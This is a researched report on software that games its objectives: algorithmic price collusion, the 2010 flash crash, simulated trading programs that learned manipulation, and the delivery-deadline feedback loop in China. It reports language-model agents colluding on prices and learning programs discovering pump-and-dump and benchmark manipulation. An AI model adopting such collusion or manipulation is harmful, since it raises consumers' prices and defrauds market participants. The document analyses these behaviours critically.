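The outcome also depends on how the market works. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the profit gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Collusion was weakest when another competitor entered and left at random, and many price cuts then became profitable. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* simulates programs that take turns setting prices. They learned to collude when there were few possible prices. As the number of possible prices grew, they increasingly settled into price cycles, though prices stayed above the competitive level.

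*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes experiments with language models, which have general knowledge and so don't have to learn pricing from nothing. Two copies of one model reached sustained collusion in 195 rounds on average, or about eight days of hourly prices. Slow learning is therefore no longer a general reason for reassurance. But sustained collusion did not emerge when the model faced a Q-learning program, so the objection that competitors must use similar software still has force. Competing German stations may have used similar software, since they could have bought it from the same vendor, but the researchers who studied them could not observe which program each station used.

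Another explanation requires no learned punishment. Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) shows mathematically that fast automated pricing can raise prices by itself. If a firm knows that its rival's software will answer any price cut within minutes, it gains little by cutting. When all firms use such software, prices can reach collusive levels without the usual collusive strategies. This explanation fits the German duopolies where both stations adopted the software, but it fits the year's delay less well. The model also predicts that prices can rise when only one firm has the better technology, which did not happen in Germany.

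### RealPage and Amazon's Project Nessie

In two American cases, the dispute is about what people designed the software to do. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to apartment landlords. Tenants filed more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023, claiming that landlords used it to coordinate on higher rents. Clark and Ershov compare the alleged arrangement to "hub-and-spoke" collusion, in which competitors coordinate through a shared middleman instead of dealing with each other directly. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) quotes a RealPage executive who, when asked what part the software had played in rising rents, answered, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly." The remark shows what the company was willing to take credit for, but an executive with software to sell may exaggerate its effect.

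A federal court had approved a settlement of nearly $360 million for renters by November 3, 2026, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). It covers people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling companies agreed to change their business practices but deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who is right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

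RealPage has also settled with the federal government, but a group of states argues that this does not end their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In September 2026 two landlords agreed to pay $9.3 million to settle a case brought by Washington, D.C. (Brown, 2026, *D.C. Landlords to Pay $9.3 Million to Settle Rent-Price Collusion Case*). These settlements show that the companies preferred paying to going to trial, but they don't establish how much the software raised rents.

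The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, alleged in a 2023 complaint that Amazon used a program called Project Nessie to identify products for which other online stores would follow an Amazon price increase. The FTC says Amazon then raised those prices and kept them high after the other stores followed, which brought in more than $1 billion. Amazon replied that the project was meant to stop its price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that it had abandoned the project years earlier. The court scheduled the trial for February 2027, so the allegation remains untested.

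If the authorities are right, people at RealPage and Amazon knew how to get competitors to keep prices up and built software to do it. The software would then have worked as intended, and neither case would involve an optimizer finding a loophole that its designers had missed.

### Whether higher petrol margins count as gaming

The German case is harder to classify. Although drivers lose, the stations wanted profit and the software delivered it, so the outcome didn't go against the operators' intentions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' wider test also considers what users intended, but the result is the same because the user here is the station owner, who has no reason to complain about higher margins.

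One can still call the result gaming if the relevant purpose is that of competition law. The law is meant to keep prices competitive, but in most countries it prohibits agreements between competitors, because courts can identify agreements. Clark and Ershov note that a company that adopts pricing software on its own would not break most countries' competition laws. Programs that learn to punish price cuts without communicating would therefore comply with the letter of the law but defeat its purpose. The analogy is imperfect, because the programs' objective was profit rather than compliance with the law.

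This case is more accurately described as software that served its operators well but harmed the public. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* similarly treats the German stations as a case of collusion between AI systems. An owner who checked a single program would find it doing what it was bought to do, because margins rose only where competing stations both used such software.

The evidence that adoption raised margins is good, though it rests on inferred adoption dates and one main instrument. The evidence that the software discovered collusion by itself is much weaker. Clark and Ershov write that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any of the software firms or petrol brands. Investigators could get much closer to an answer by rerunning the pricing program, which they can't do with a human manager. Calvano and colleagues propose that competition authorities demand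 the software from companies and test it in a simulated market. If the program responded to a forced price cut by starting a price war and then restoring the old price, that would be evidence of a collusive strategy. Its training history could show whether it learned the strategy or someone programmed it in.

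## The 2010 flash crash and what trading software has been shown to learn

Nobody outside the companies knows what rule the German petrol stations' software followed, but investigators do know the automated trading rule at the center of the flash crash of May 6, 2010. That afternoon the main US stock indexes, already down over 4% from the previous day's close, fell another 5–6% in minutes and recovered almost as fast.

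Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, released joint findings on September 30, 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The findings center on one very large order to sell futures, which the seller's program carried out at a speed that depended only on trading volume.

### A sale paced by trading volume

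The order was for E-mini contracts, futures that rise and fall with the S&P 500 index of large American companies. An investor who owns shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, because the seller gains when the index falls. According to an edited summary of the staff findings in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), a mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. It used a program with a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

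A large seller doesn't want to sell faster than others are willing to buy, because that drives down the price it receives. Liquidity, the market's capacity to absorb orders without a large price change, is hard to measure directly, so the rule used volume as a proxy. CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, defended the seller by explaining that the 9% target was meant to make the orders "dynamically adapt to market liquidity".

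But volume counts every trade, including resales. If the program sells a contract to one fast trader, who sells it to a second, who sells it to a third, volume rises by three. The market has absorbed only one contract, and the third trader may want to sell it too.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can make the program sell faster. Suppose other people trade 50,000 contracts a minute whatever the program does. In one case, long-term investors buy the program's contracts and keep them. In the other, fast traders trade the contracts among themselves, so each changes hands ten times within the minute.

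| Minute | Program's sales if each contract changes hands once | Program's sales if each changes hands ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| 2 | 4,905 | 8,550 |
| 3 | 4,941 | 12,195 |
| 4 | 4,945 | 15,476 |
| 5 | 4,945 | 18,428 |

If each contract changes hands *m* times, the program's sales *s* follow this rule:

$$s_{t+1} = 0.09\,(50{,}000 + m\,s_t)$$

Each extra contract the program sells in one minute leads it to sell 0.09*m* more in the next. Once *m* exceeds about 11, 0.09*m* is greater than one, and sales keep accelerating until the order runs out, even if the number of people who want to keep the contracts stays the same.

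The staffs described a milder version of this. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell quickly and rarely hold much, probably bought the first contracts. They built up a net holding of about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. During those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, and the sell program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. Shortly afterward, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. The staffs called this a "hot-potato" effect and concluded that high volume is not necessarily a reliable sign of liquidity, especially when prices are volatile.

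### Twenty minutes on May 6

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:30 p.m. | After bad news about European debt, the Dow Jones index is down about 2.5%. Waiting buy orders for E-minis have shrunk by 55% since the morning, to $2.65 billion. |
| 2:32 | The sell program starts. |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | It falls another 1.7%. Waiting buy orders are down to about $58 million, under 1% of the morning's level. |
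| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover. |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes. |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at ordinary prices. |

The damage to individual shares was worse. Many firms' trading systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, and a significant number of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew. Some orders could then be filled only at "stub quotes", placeholder offers that nobody expects to use. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later canceled all these trades.

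The same fund company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year. For that sale it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price, time and volume, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. On May 6, selling the same number took about 20 minutes. The comparison suggests that the choice of rule mattered a lot, although market conditions also differed.

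### The dispute over the cause

News reports named the seller as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quoted a company statement that its trades made up 1% of the day's E-mini volume and that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily. CME Group said the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

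The percentages rely on trading volume, the same poor measure the program used. When fast traders resell the same contracts to each other, any one seller's share of volume looks small. Net sales are more informative. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the program sold about 35,000 contracts. All the investors who were reducing their positions, rather than trading back and forth, sold just over 80,000 on balance, while investors on the other side bought only about 50,000. The program therefore made up roughly two-fifths of the net selling, and it sold more than the gap of about 30,000 contracts between the two groups.

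CME Group's point about timing is harder to answer. The program sold about 2,700 contracts a minute before the low, then sold its last 40,000 in about six minutes, or about 6,700 a minute, while prices rose. So fast selling by this program was not enough to cause a crash unless buyers were also scarce, and they had become scarce before the program started selling. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

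Later academic work mostly fits this mixed explanation. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used trading records from every E-mini account on May 6 and the three days before. It found that the relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and price changes stayed the same during the crash, while the relationship for slower intermediaries changed. The two groups' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the order, so they could not have absorbed it. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the official account drew on an early version of their analysis, so the paper does not independently confirm that account.

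Kirilenko and colleagues also summarize rival studies. Easley, Lopez and O'Hara found abnormal order flow in the hours before the crash. The data company Nanex argued that the seller's program only placed orders that waited for buyers, which would mean that it did not push the price down itself. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were to sell immediately. They also suggested that the usual link between the prices of E-minis and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down.

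In April 2015, five years after the crash, police in London arrested another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' home. According to DW's *'Flash crash' trader pleads guilty in US* (2016), US prosecutors said he used a modified computer program to place large sell orders, which pushed prices down, and then canceled the orders and bought at the lower price. Placing orders with the intent to cancel them is called spoofing.

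Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016. DW wrote that his spoofing "triggered" the crash, but Fortune's *'Flash Crash' Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) says he was charged with contributing to it. When a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said his trades "may have contributed". The plea establishes that he spoofed, but not how much of the fall he caused. After his arrest, CME Group (2015) repeated that the futures market had not caused the crash and said that regulators agreed, which is hard to reconcile with the staffs' account of how the selling spread from E-minis to shares.

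Sarao's program did what he wanted, so his case is deliberate manipulation, not objective gaming. The 9% rule is a better example of gaming, of the kind that designers write into a program. The objective is on record, the program kept fairly close to it, and the outcome defeated the regulators' aim of keeping the market orderly. It may also have defeated the seller's purpose, since the program sold 35,000 contracts into a falling market, but the company defended the sale. The evidence supports treating the rule as one cause of the crash but does not show how much it contributed.

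### Programs that learned to manipulate simulated markets

People chose the 9% rule and decided that Sarao's program should spoof. Researchers have used simulations to test whether a program given only the goal of making money would learn to manipulate the market by itself.

The evidence is weakest for spoofing. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, modeled it with reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. But Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, point out that this line of work defines the manipulative actions in advance. The program therefore learns when spoofing is profitable, given the trading costs, penalties and liquidity, but doesn't come up with spoofing on its own.

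Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, put a program with no built-in trading ideas into a simulated market. The market had 900 ordinary traders, who based their orders on a share's underlying value, its recent price trend and chance. The program's strategy was a list of 800 moves, each to buy one share, sell one or do nothing. Mizuta started with 10,000 random lists, kept the most profitable, mixed and altered them to produce new ones, and repeated this for 1,500 generations, which took 15 million runs of the market.

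The winning list began with heavy buying, which raised the price. Trend-following traders kept buying and pushed it up further, and the program sold to them at a profit. This is a "pump and dump", a well-known form of manipulation. When Mizuta trained the program on a fixed record of prices, which its own orders could not affect, it just bought shares while they were cheap.

That comparison matters because developers usually test trading programs on past prices (backtesting), where the program's orders don't move the price and it can't learn to profit from moving it. The evidence for the main result is limited, though. The ordinary traders behaved identically in every run unless the program's orders changed something, so the program in effect memorized how to manipulate one particular afternoon. Mizuta also ran the experiment only once, arguing that one success is enough to show that a program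 can discover manipulation.

Tsaknaki and colleagues tested how easily a program could learn the trick when prices also move at random. In their simulated market, an order ten times as large moves the price only about 26% more. A trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases, then sell everything at once without lowering it much. The program trained for 500 rounds of 21 trades each and had to end every round with no shares. It learned to buy in the first 20 trades and sell in the last.

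Whether this made money depended on volatility, the size of the random price movements. The researchers estimated a realistic level from Microsoft's share price. At that level, the program's average profit over 1,000 test rounds was too small to distinguish from luck. The same was true of a strategy calculated with full knowledge of the market. The program earned a statistically significant profit only at the two lower levels, both less than a fifth of the realistic one. The set-up may also have helped the program, because the reward at each step favored buying and the rules forced a sale at the end.

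In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2022), Shearer and Rauterberg studied a different target, the financial benchmark. This is a published figure calculated from trades, such as an average price, that determines what people owe each other under other contracts. A trader who receives $1,000 for every cent the benchmark rises could overpay by $3,000 in the market to raise it by five cents and still come out $2,000 ahead.

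In the simulation, ordinary traders followed very simple strategies, while the manipulator used either a simple strategy or one produced by reinforcement learning. The manipulator earned significantly more from the benchmark but less from its trades in the market, so a supervisor who looked only at those trades would see someone trading badly. Shearer and Rauterberg conclude that manipulation would hurt the market and anyone with the opposite stake in the benchmark.

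Other simulations involve groups of programs. *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein's 2026 paper for the European Central Bank, describes two studies with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. In the first, learning programs played speculators who receive information about an asset's value. If they all trade hard on the information, they reduce each other's profits. The programs learned, without communicating, to trade more cautiously, as a cartel would. The simulated sellers of goods similarly learned to keep prices high.

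The programs colluded for one of two reasons, depending on how much random trading there was. When there was little, they learned that trading too aggressively would push the price past a threshold and trigger aggressive trading by the others. When there was a lot, they abandoned aggressive strategies altogether after a few bad results, which Goldstein and his co-researchers call "artificial stupidity". At intermediate levels, they did not collude.

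The second study used programs that could plan ahead. When an asset's value rose, the programs jointly pushed its price up too far and then brought it back down, making money from trend-following traders.

Goldstein considers such results credible guides to real markets because, unlike human subjects, programs don't know whether they are in an experiment. But the simulated market may not resemble a real one, which is a larger problem. In Mizuta's work, the manipulation vanished when the program's orders stopped affecting prices, and in the work of Tsaknaki and colleagues, the profit was lost in realistic levels of noise.

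### What regulators have found in live markets

The AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, investigated the software of several high-frequency trading firms in 2022 and published the results in 2023 in *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*. Between 80% and 100% of the firms' programs for trading shares and futures had a machine-learning component. Nearly all of these components predicted prices, and people had written the rules for acting on the predictions. For example, a program might send a buy order whenever the model predicted that the price would rise within a second.

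The AFM found no reinforcement learning in use, so none of these programs could develop its own strategy for making money. Some firms said they might adopt it in the near future. The regulator thought such a program would probably learn to manipulate the market if that was profitable. It was also concerned that the firms' current models might be easy to manipulate, because they relied heavily on the list of waiting orders, which a spoofer can distort.

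The AFM's investigation documented no learned manipulation in a live market, and Goldstein's 2026 paper relies on simulations. The programs used by the firms in the Dutch sample had probably not learned to manipulate markets in 2022, because they lacked the freedom to learn such a strategy. But the AFM relied on surveys and interviews, covered only a few firms, and warned that its findings could soon be out of date, so they are weak evidence about trading software four years later.

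Elsewhere, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because regulators would have trouble recognizing one. Goldstein writes that no data are available on which traders use which algorithms. Monitoring orders could catch a program that spoofs, but the orders alone wouldn't show whether it had learned to spoof or someone had programmed it to. The AFM adds that manipulation across several markets or asset types could be difficult to detect.

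Even spoofing by a person took years to uncover. The summary of the 2010 findings did not mention it, and Sarao remained free until 2015. According to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*, he then explained to investigators how to spot cheats and helped the government reprogram its detection software. Prosecutors have since charged more than a dozen people with spoofing. That rise in cases came at least partly from better detection. A program that had taught itself to spoof could not help investigators in this way.

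The law may also keep such cases from being documented. Mizuta cites the legal scholar Gregory Scopino, who argued that under US rules, a person who builds a trading program without intending manipulation may not be liable if the program manipulates the market. If so, prosecutors looking for intent would have little reason to pursue the case.

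## Food delivery deadlines in China

Critics of China's food delivery companies describe a feedback loop involving human workers. A similar loop occurred in the flash crash, when the seller's program sped up in response to trading volume that its own sales had helped to create. Delivery software sets deadlines using records of past deliveries. Riders on electric scooters break traffic rules to meet the deadlines, their faster times enter the records, and later deadlines get shorter. The criticism has mostly concerned Meituan and its rival Ele.me, which together controlled almost 98% of the market (Sheehan and Du, 2022, *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*).

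### How the software assigns orders and sets deadlines

Meituan delivers more than 60 million orders a day. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Meituan’s Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World’s Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network*, describe how its software assigns them. Every 30 seconds, in each city, the system goes through three steps:

1. It plans how each candidate rider would fit a new order into the trips the rider already has to make.
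2. It scores each pairing of rider and order, for example on how late the food would be and how much farther the rider would have to travel.
3. It searches for the set of assignments with the best scores overall.

At the noon peak, one rider may have up to five orders. Batching them saves distance, but a single slow kitchen can then make all the rider's later deliveries late. Meituan has said it prefers riders who have time to spare and would need only a small detour, according to Huanqiu's *进一步落实“算法取中”,美团外卖公开“订单分配”计算规则*. It also admitted it has trouble locating riders indoors and near elevated roads, so it sometimes assigns them orders they can't deliver on time.

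The software needs an expected time to determine whether a delivery is late. A summary of a Meituan engineering post describes the model that predicts this time. The prediction has to account for the trip to the restaurant, the cooking, the wait, the trip to the customer and the rider's other orders. The model's inputs include riders' past movements. *到达时间预测两则*, notes on Meituan's posts by the blogger shiina18 (2022), also lists each restaurant's average past delivery time. Riders add to the data by checking in after each delivery. Meituan's *Improving Food Delivery ETA Prediction with GBDT Feature Construction* describes an earlier version of the model that also learned from past deliveries. A logistics team at Alibaba built a comparable model for Ele.me that includes information about the individual rider (Alibaba Cloud's *How AI Predicts Food Delivery Times*).

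In training, Meituan penalized the model more when food arrived after the predicted time than when it arrived before. If *d* is the prediction and *T* the actual time, the summary's figures give this penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases}1.2\,(d-T) & \text{if the food arrives early}\\ 1.8\,(T-d) & \text{if the food arrives late}\end{cases}$$

Adding a minute to the predicted delivery time raises the penalty by 1.2 points for each early delivery and lowers it by 1.8 points for each late one. These effects balance when 1.2*p* = 1.8(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of early deliveries, which gives *p* = 0.6. Equal penalties would give 0.5, so the asymmetry makes predicted times slightly longer. Meituan then adds time for orders that are hard to predict, using their distance, their price and a statistical measure of uncertainty.

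This design is sensible for a company that worries about disappointing its customers. But the 60% is based on riders' actual delivery times, so if every rider starts arriving three minutes sooner, the time that 60% of deliveries beat also drops by three minutes.

The companies expected far more than 60% of deliveries to be on time. The Chinese magazine *Renwu* described their penalties in "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", a September 2020 investigation that the website Chuang (2020) translated into English. Meituan's gig riders lost half their fee if they were even a minute late. A rider in Hunan said he lost 0.1 yuan per order if his punctuality fell below 98%, and 0.2 yuan if it fell below 97%. Another rider could earn a weekly bonus of 140 yuan for 140 orders at 97% punctuality. If Meituan used the model's raw prediction as the deadline, either the added time or faster riding had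 to make up the difference between 60% and 97%.

The time a customer sees can also differ from the rider's deadline. One new Meituan rider met an angry customer whose phone showed a delivery time ten minutes earlier than the one on his own. So the prediction model doesn't necessarily set the deadline that determines a rider's pay, although Sina Online's commentary *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) says platforms judged riders' punctuality against the predicted time.

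### The proposed loop in numbers

Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) calls the process a "vicious cycle" in which riders "race the machine to meet time goals only to see them reduced". In an example with invented numbers, a delivery takes 38 minutes if the rider obeys the law, and the first deadline is 40 minutes. Riders aim to arrive four minutes early because elevators and kitchens are unpredictable. The software sets each new deadline one minute above the average recorded time.

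| Round | Deadline | Recorded time | Minutes saved by breaking rules | Next deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 36 | 2 | 37 |
| 2 | 37 | 33 | 5 | 34 |
| 3 | 34 | 30 | 8 | 31 |

Nobody has to decide to shorten the deadline. If riders leave a margin of *m* minutes and the software adds an allowance of *b*, each deadline follows from the one before:

$$D_{\text{next}} = D - m + b$$

The deadline falls whenever the riders' margin is larger than the software's allowance, and stops falling when riders can't go any faster. If the fastest possible delivery takes 28 minutes and the allowance is one minute, the deadline settles at 29 minutes, and a rider who obeys the law is nine minutes late every time. Steady deadlines therefore don't prove that the loop never operated.

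Each rider gains by speeding, since one person's delivery times barely affect the average, but riders as a group lose because their faster times lead to tighter deadlines. By contrast, publishers who adapted to Facebook's ranking formula got more readers.

### What Renwu and Sun Ping found

*Renwu* spent six months on its investigation and spoke to about 30 riders. Its best-known figures come from Jin Zhuangzhuang, who managed a Meituan delivery station for three years. He said the longest time allowed for a three-kilometer delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Riders also described later cuts. An Ele.me rider in Beijing had always had at least 32 minutes for two kilometers until October 2019, when the limit fell to 30.

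One rider in a Shanghai suburb said he rode against traffic on almost every order, saving about five minutes each time. Another estimated that obeying every traffic law would halve the number of orders he could deliver in a day. Riders are paid per order, so they would have a reason to hurry even if nobody fined them for lateness.

Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had been in contact with nearly a hundred riders over four years. She called their rule-breaking an "inverse algorithm", a way of working that the software had forced on them, and told *Renwu* that shrinking delivery times were the most important cause of the rise in accidents. Her fieldwork is good evidence of why riders say they break the rules, but it can't measure how many accidents the deadlines caused.

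The police figures show that the work was dangerous, but not whether each trip became riskier. Sixth Tone's *After Viral Exposé, China's Takeout Platforms Vow to 'Do Better'* reports that a delivery rider's accident caused a death or serious injury every 2.5 days in Shanghai in 2017. *Renwu* cites 196 accidents in Chengdu in 2018, with 155 people killed or injured. Caixin reports 325 accidents involving food and parcel riders in Shanghai in the first half of 2019, with five deaths and 324 injuries. Meituan and Ele.me riders each accounted for about a third. The figures don't include the number of orders or kilometers, and the industry was growing fast, so accidents could have multiplied even if each trip was no riskier than before.

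Some of the danger came from the routes. A rider in Guizhou gave *Renwu* a screenshot in which Meituan's navigation told him to ride against traffic for nearly two kilometers. The video blogger Caodao, who worked for Meituan for a few days, found that the app had given her walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic, and said it also calculated delivery times from the shortest route. Others, including a rider who told Sun, "The system thinks we are helicopters, but we are not," complained that distances were measured in a straight line.

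Bad maps could make a deadline too short from the first day, even if the software had learned nothing from riders who speed. If it used walking directions for people on scooters, its designers had built in that mismatch.

### What the companies decided and what the software learned

Much of the feedback loop is documented: Meituan's prediction model learned from past deliveries, riders broke rules to save time, and delivery time limits fell. Nobody outside the companies has measured how much of that drop the rule-breaking caused, because the companies did not publish their training data.

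There are at least two other explanations for the shorter deadlines. One is that managers cut them. Jin received three "speed up" notices from Meituan between 2016 and 2019, and limits of 60 and 45 minutes look more like numbers a person chose than a model's output. Sun, who also corresponded with the programmers, concluded that they were carrying out the platform's decisions. Meituan had good reason to shorten deadlines, since it was competing with Ele.me on speed. A summary of another Meituan post presents the fall in delivery times from about an hour to about 30 minutes as an achievement.

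The other explanation is better dispatching. Liang and colleagues report that after Meituan introduced its current system in 2019, average delivery time fell by 20.96% and the distance traveled per order by 23.77%. Riders who travel less for each order can deliver it sooner without riding faster. This before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the software's effect from that of other changes, and it covers a later period than Jin's figures. But Meituan had already reported in 2017 that four riders could do work that previously required five.

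The most direct official evidence for the loop is the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's May 2025 reply to a city legislator, *对市十六届人大三次会议第0115号代表建议的答复* (2025). The reply refers to public concern that traffic violations kept shortening estimated delivery times. The regulator wrote that platforms had responded by removing orders with obviously short times, and orders involving traffic violations, from the samples their algorithms use.

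If the platforms had to remove those orders, the samples must have contained them, and rule-breaking had probably fed into the estimates. The regulator did not say how many orders the platforms removed or how much the estimates rose afterward, so the effect could have been large or trivial. The remedy is also incomplete, because a platform can exclude only the violations it learns about from police alerts or a rider's GPS track, and a rider who runs one red light may save too little time to stand out.

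Evidence from outside China doesn't settle the question. *Improving ETA Prediction Accuracy for Long-tail Events* (Lu, 2021), an engineering post from the American delivery company DoorDash, attributes errors in the arrival times shown to customers to large deviations from the average that happen fairly often but are hard to predict. This is an ordinary forecasting problem, and the post contains no evidence that couriers' shortcuts had made the forecasts too short. It is also the company's own account, not an official finding.

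The Chinese case therefore passes the first three tests for a documented case more easily than the fourth. Meituan's own publications establish that it was trying to reduce lateness and distance, and delivery times fell. The purpose that failed was road safety, for riders and everyone else on the street. Liang and colleagues themselves write that riders want to earn a decent wage in a safe environment. The evidence that deadlines led riders to break rules is strong, though it is testimony. The claim that the software then turned those violations into shorter deadlines rests mostly on inference. Meituan wanted fast, cheap delivery and got it, so its own intention was not obviously defeated.

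### From the eight-minute buffer to rules on algorithms

Both companies responded within a day of *Renwu*'s report. Meituan promised riders an eight-minute buffer and longer time limits in bad weather. Ele.me added a button that let customers give the rider five or ten more minutes. Many people criticized the button for passing the company's responsibility on to its customers.

In the invented example, eight extra minutes would raise the software's allowance from one minute to nine. That is more than the riders' margin of four, so deadlines would start to rise, but only if riders used the time to slow down. One commenter quoted by Sixth Tone predicted that they would take more orders instead, and riders paid per order have good reason to do so.

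In July 2021, seven government agencies told platforms not to assess riders by the "strictest algorithm" and to use a "moderate algorithm" with looser time limits. A month later, China's internet regulator published draft rules on recommendation algorithms, including a provision on software that dispatches workers. Sheehan and Du describe the provision as vaguely worded, but it required both companies to file descriptions of their algorithms in a public registry. An employee at one of the companies said that adjusting the delivery algorithms had become a top engineering priority.

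Meituan explained its new method that September. It calculates four times for each order and uses the longest, according to Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021). One comes from the machine-learning model. Meituan calls the other three "protection times":

- The city time reflects local geography and traffic.
- The segment time adds up how long each step of a delivery typically takes.
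- The distance time depends mainly on how far the rider has to go.

Using the longest of the four estimates can break the loop if at least one of them doesn't depend on how fast riders have been going. Suppose the model gives 31 minutes, the segment time is 33, the city time is 34 and the distance time is 38. If speeding lowers the first two by three minutes each, the rider still gets 38. Speeding can lower the segment time because what a step "typically takes" presumably comes from riders' records. Whether the distance time helps depends on the speed Meituan assumes, which Caixin's report on the disclosure doesn't give. Caixin also noted that the changes might not fix the unsafe routes.

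Later rules specified some of these numbers. A Shanghai trade association's 2023 standard requires at least 30 minutes for deliveries of up to three kilometers and 45 minutes for those between three and five, according to the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0958号代表建议的答复* (2026). The standard is not very generous, since it would have allowed both Jin's 38 minutes for three kilometers and the 30 minutes for two kilometers that worried the rider in Beijing.

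Under a national standard from December 2025, platforms should assume an average scooter speed of no more than 15 kilometers an hour. At that speed, a three-kilometer ride takes 12 minutes. A model trained on riders averaging 25 kilometers an hour would allow only about seven. The fixed limit doesn't rise when riders hurry, as a learned speed would. But the standard is voluntary, and it covers only riding time, not the time spent on cooking or in elevators. As of May 2026, no Chinese law set a specific delivery time, according to the Shanghai regulator.

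In December 2024, Meituan also promised to replace fines for lateness with a points system by the end of 2025, and it had already done so in 80 cities, according to TechNode's *Meituan addresses rider conditions with pledge to end delivery time penalties* (2024). Riders now have a safety score that takes account of traffic violations and accidents, and those with low scores get fewer orders or have to take training, according to the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *对市十六届人大四次会议第1220号代表建议的答复* (2026). The safety score gives riders a reason to obey the law, which the lateness fines did not, but it could also give them a reason not to report minor accidents.

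### Stopping the clock at red lights

In August 2026, Meituan, JD.com and Alibaba's Taobao Flash agreed to further changes after talks in Beijing with riders, academics and lawmakers (MLex, *China food-delivery giants ease algorithmic strain on riders amid regulatory push*, 2026). The most notable was a system that gives riders back the time they spend at red lights. Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) reports that a pilot began in Suzhou on July 31 and expanded to parts of Beijing on August 13 and to Wuxi and Qingdao on August 17. Meituan expected the system to cover more than a million riders by the end of the year.

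The app combines live data from traffic lights with the rider's location, direction and route. When the rider stops at a red light, the app shows a countdown and records the wait, then extends the deadline by that amount.

Meituan told Sixth Tone that it had previously estimated red-light waits from "offline data and algorithmic prediction", which was less precise for electric bikes. So the old deadlines included some time for red lights, even though the clock kept running during the wait. Meituan did not say whether the offline data came from riders who often ran the lights. If it did, the estimated waits would have been too short, as expected from the loop.

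The new system removes one reason to run a red light. A rider with ten minutes left who waits 90 seconds at a red light still has ten minutes when it turns green, the same as a rider who runs it. Running the light therefore no longer helps a rider meet the deadline, but it still gets them to the next order 90 seconds sooner. A rider in Suzhou told Chinese media that riders "definitely won't have to run red lights anymore", which is true as far as the deadline goes.

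### Whether the remedies have reduced accidents

Six years after *Renwu*'s investigation, there is still little evidence of whether any of this has made riding safer. The Shanghai regulator's replies list many measures but give no before-and-after count of violations or accidents, and the reports on the red-light pilots include no such figures. GMT8 Press' *Over 400,000 people actively participated in the "Do Not Run Red Lights* (2026) reports that Meituan's February 2026 campaign against running red lights had over 400,000 participants and a bonus budget of 100 million yuan, but these figures don't show whether riders ran fewer red lights.

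A survey of 2,569 people in Shanghai suggests that traffic violations by riders were still common more than four years after the eight-minute buffer. In Xinmin Evening News' *违法行为频发或因平台“计件制”？* ("Are Frequent Violations Due to Platforms' Pay per Order?", 2025), 91.5% of respondents said they had seen riders break traffic rules. About half had often seen speeding and a third had seen riders run red lights. Asked for the causes, 58.6% named poor safety awareness and 46% the design of the platforms' systems. But almost anyone in a large city will have seen a rider break a rule at some point, so the 91.5% would hardly change even if violations fell by half. The survey also has no earlier figure for comparison.

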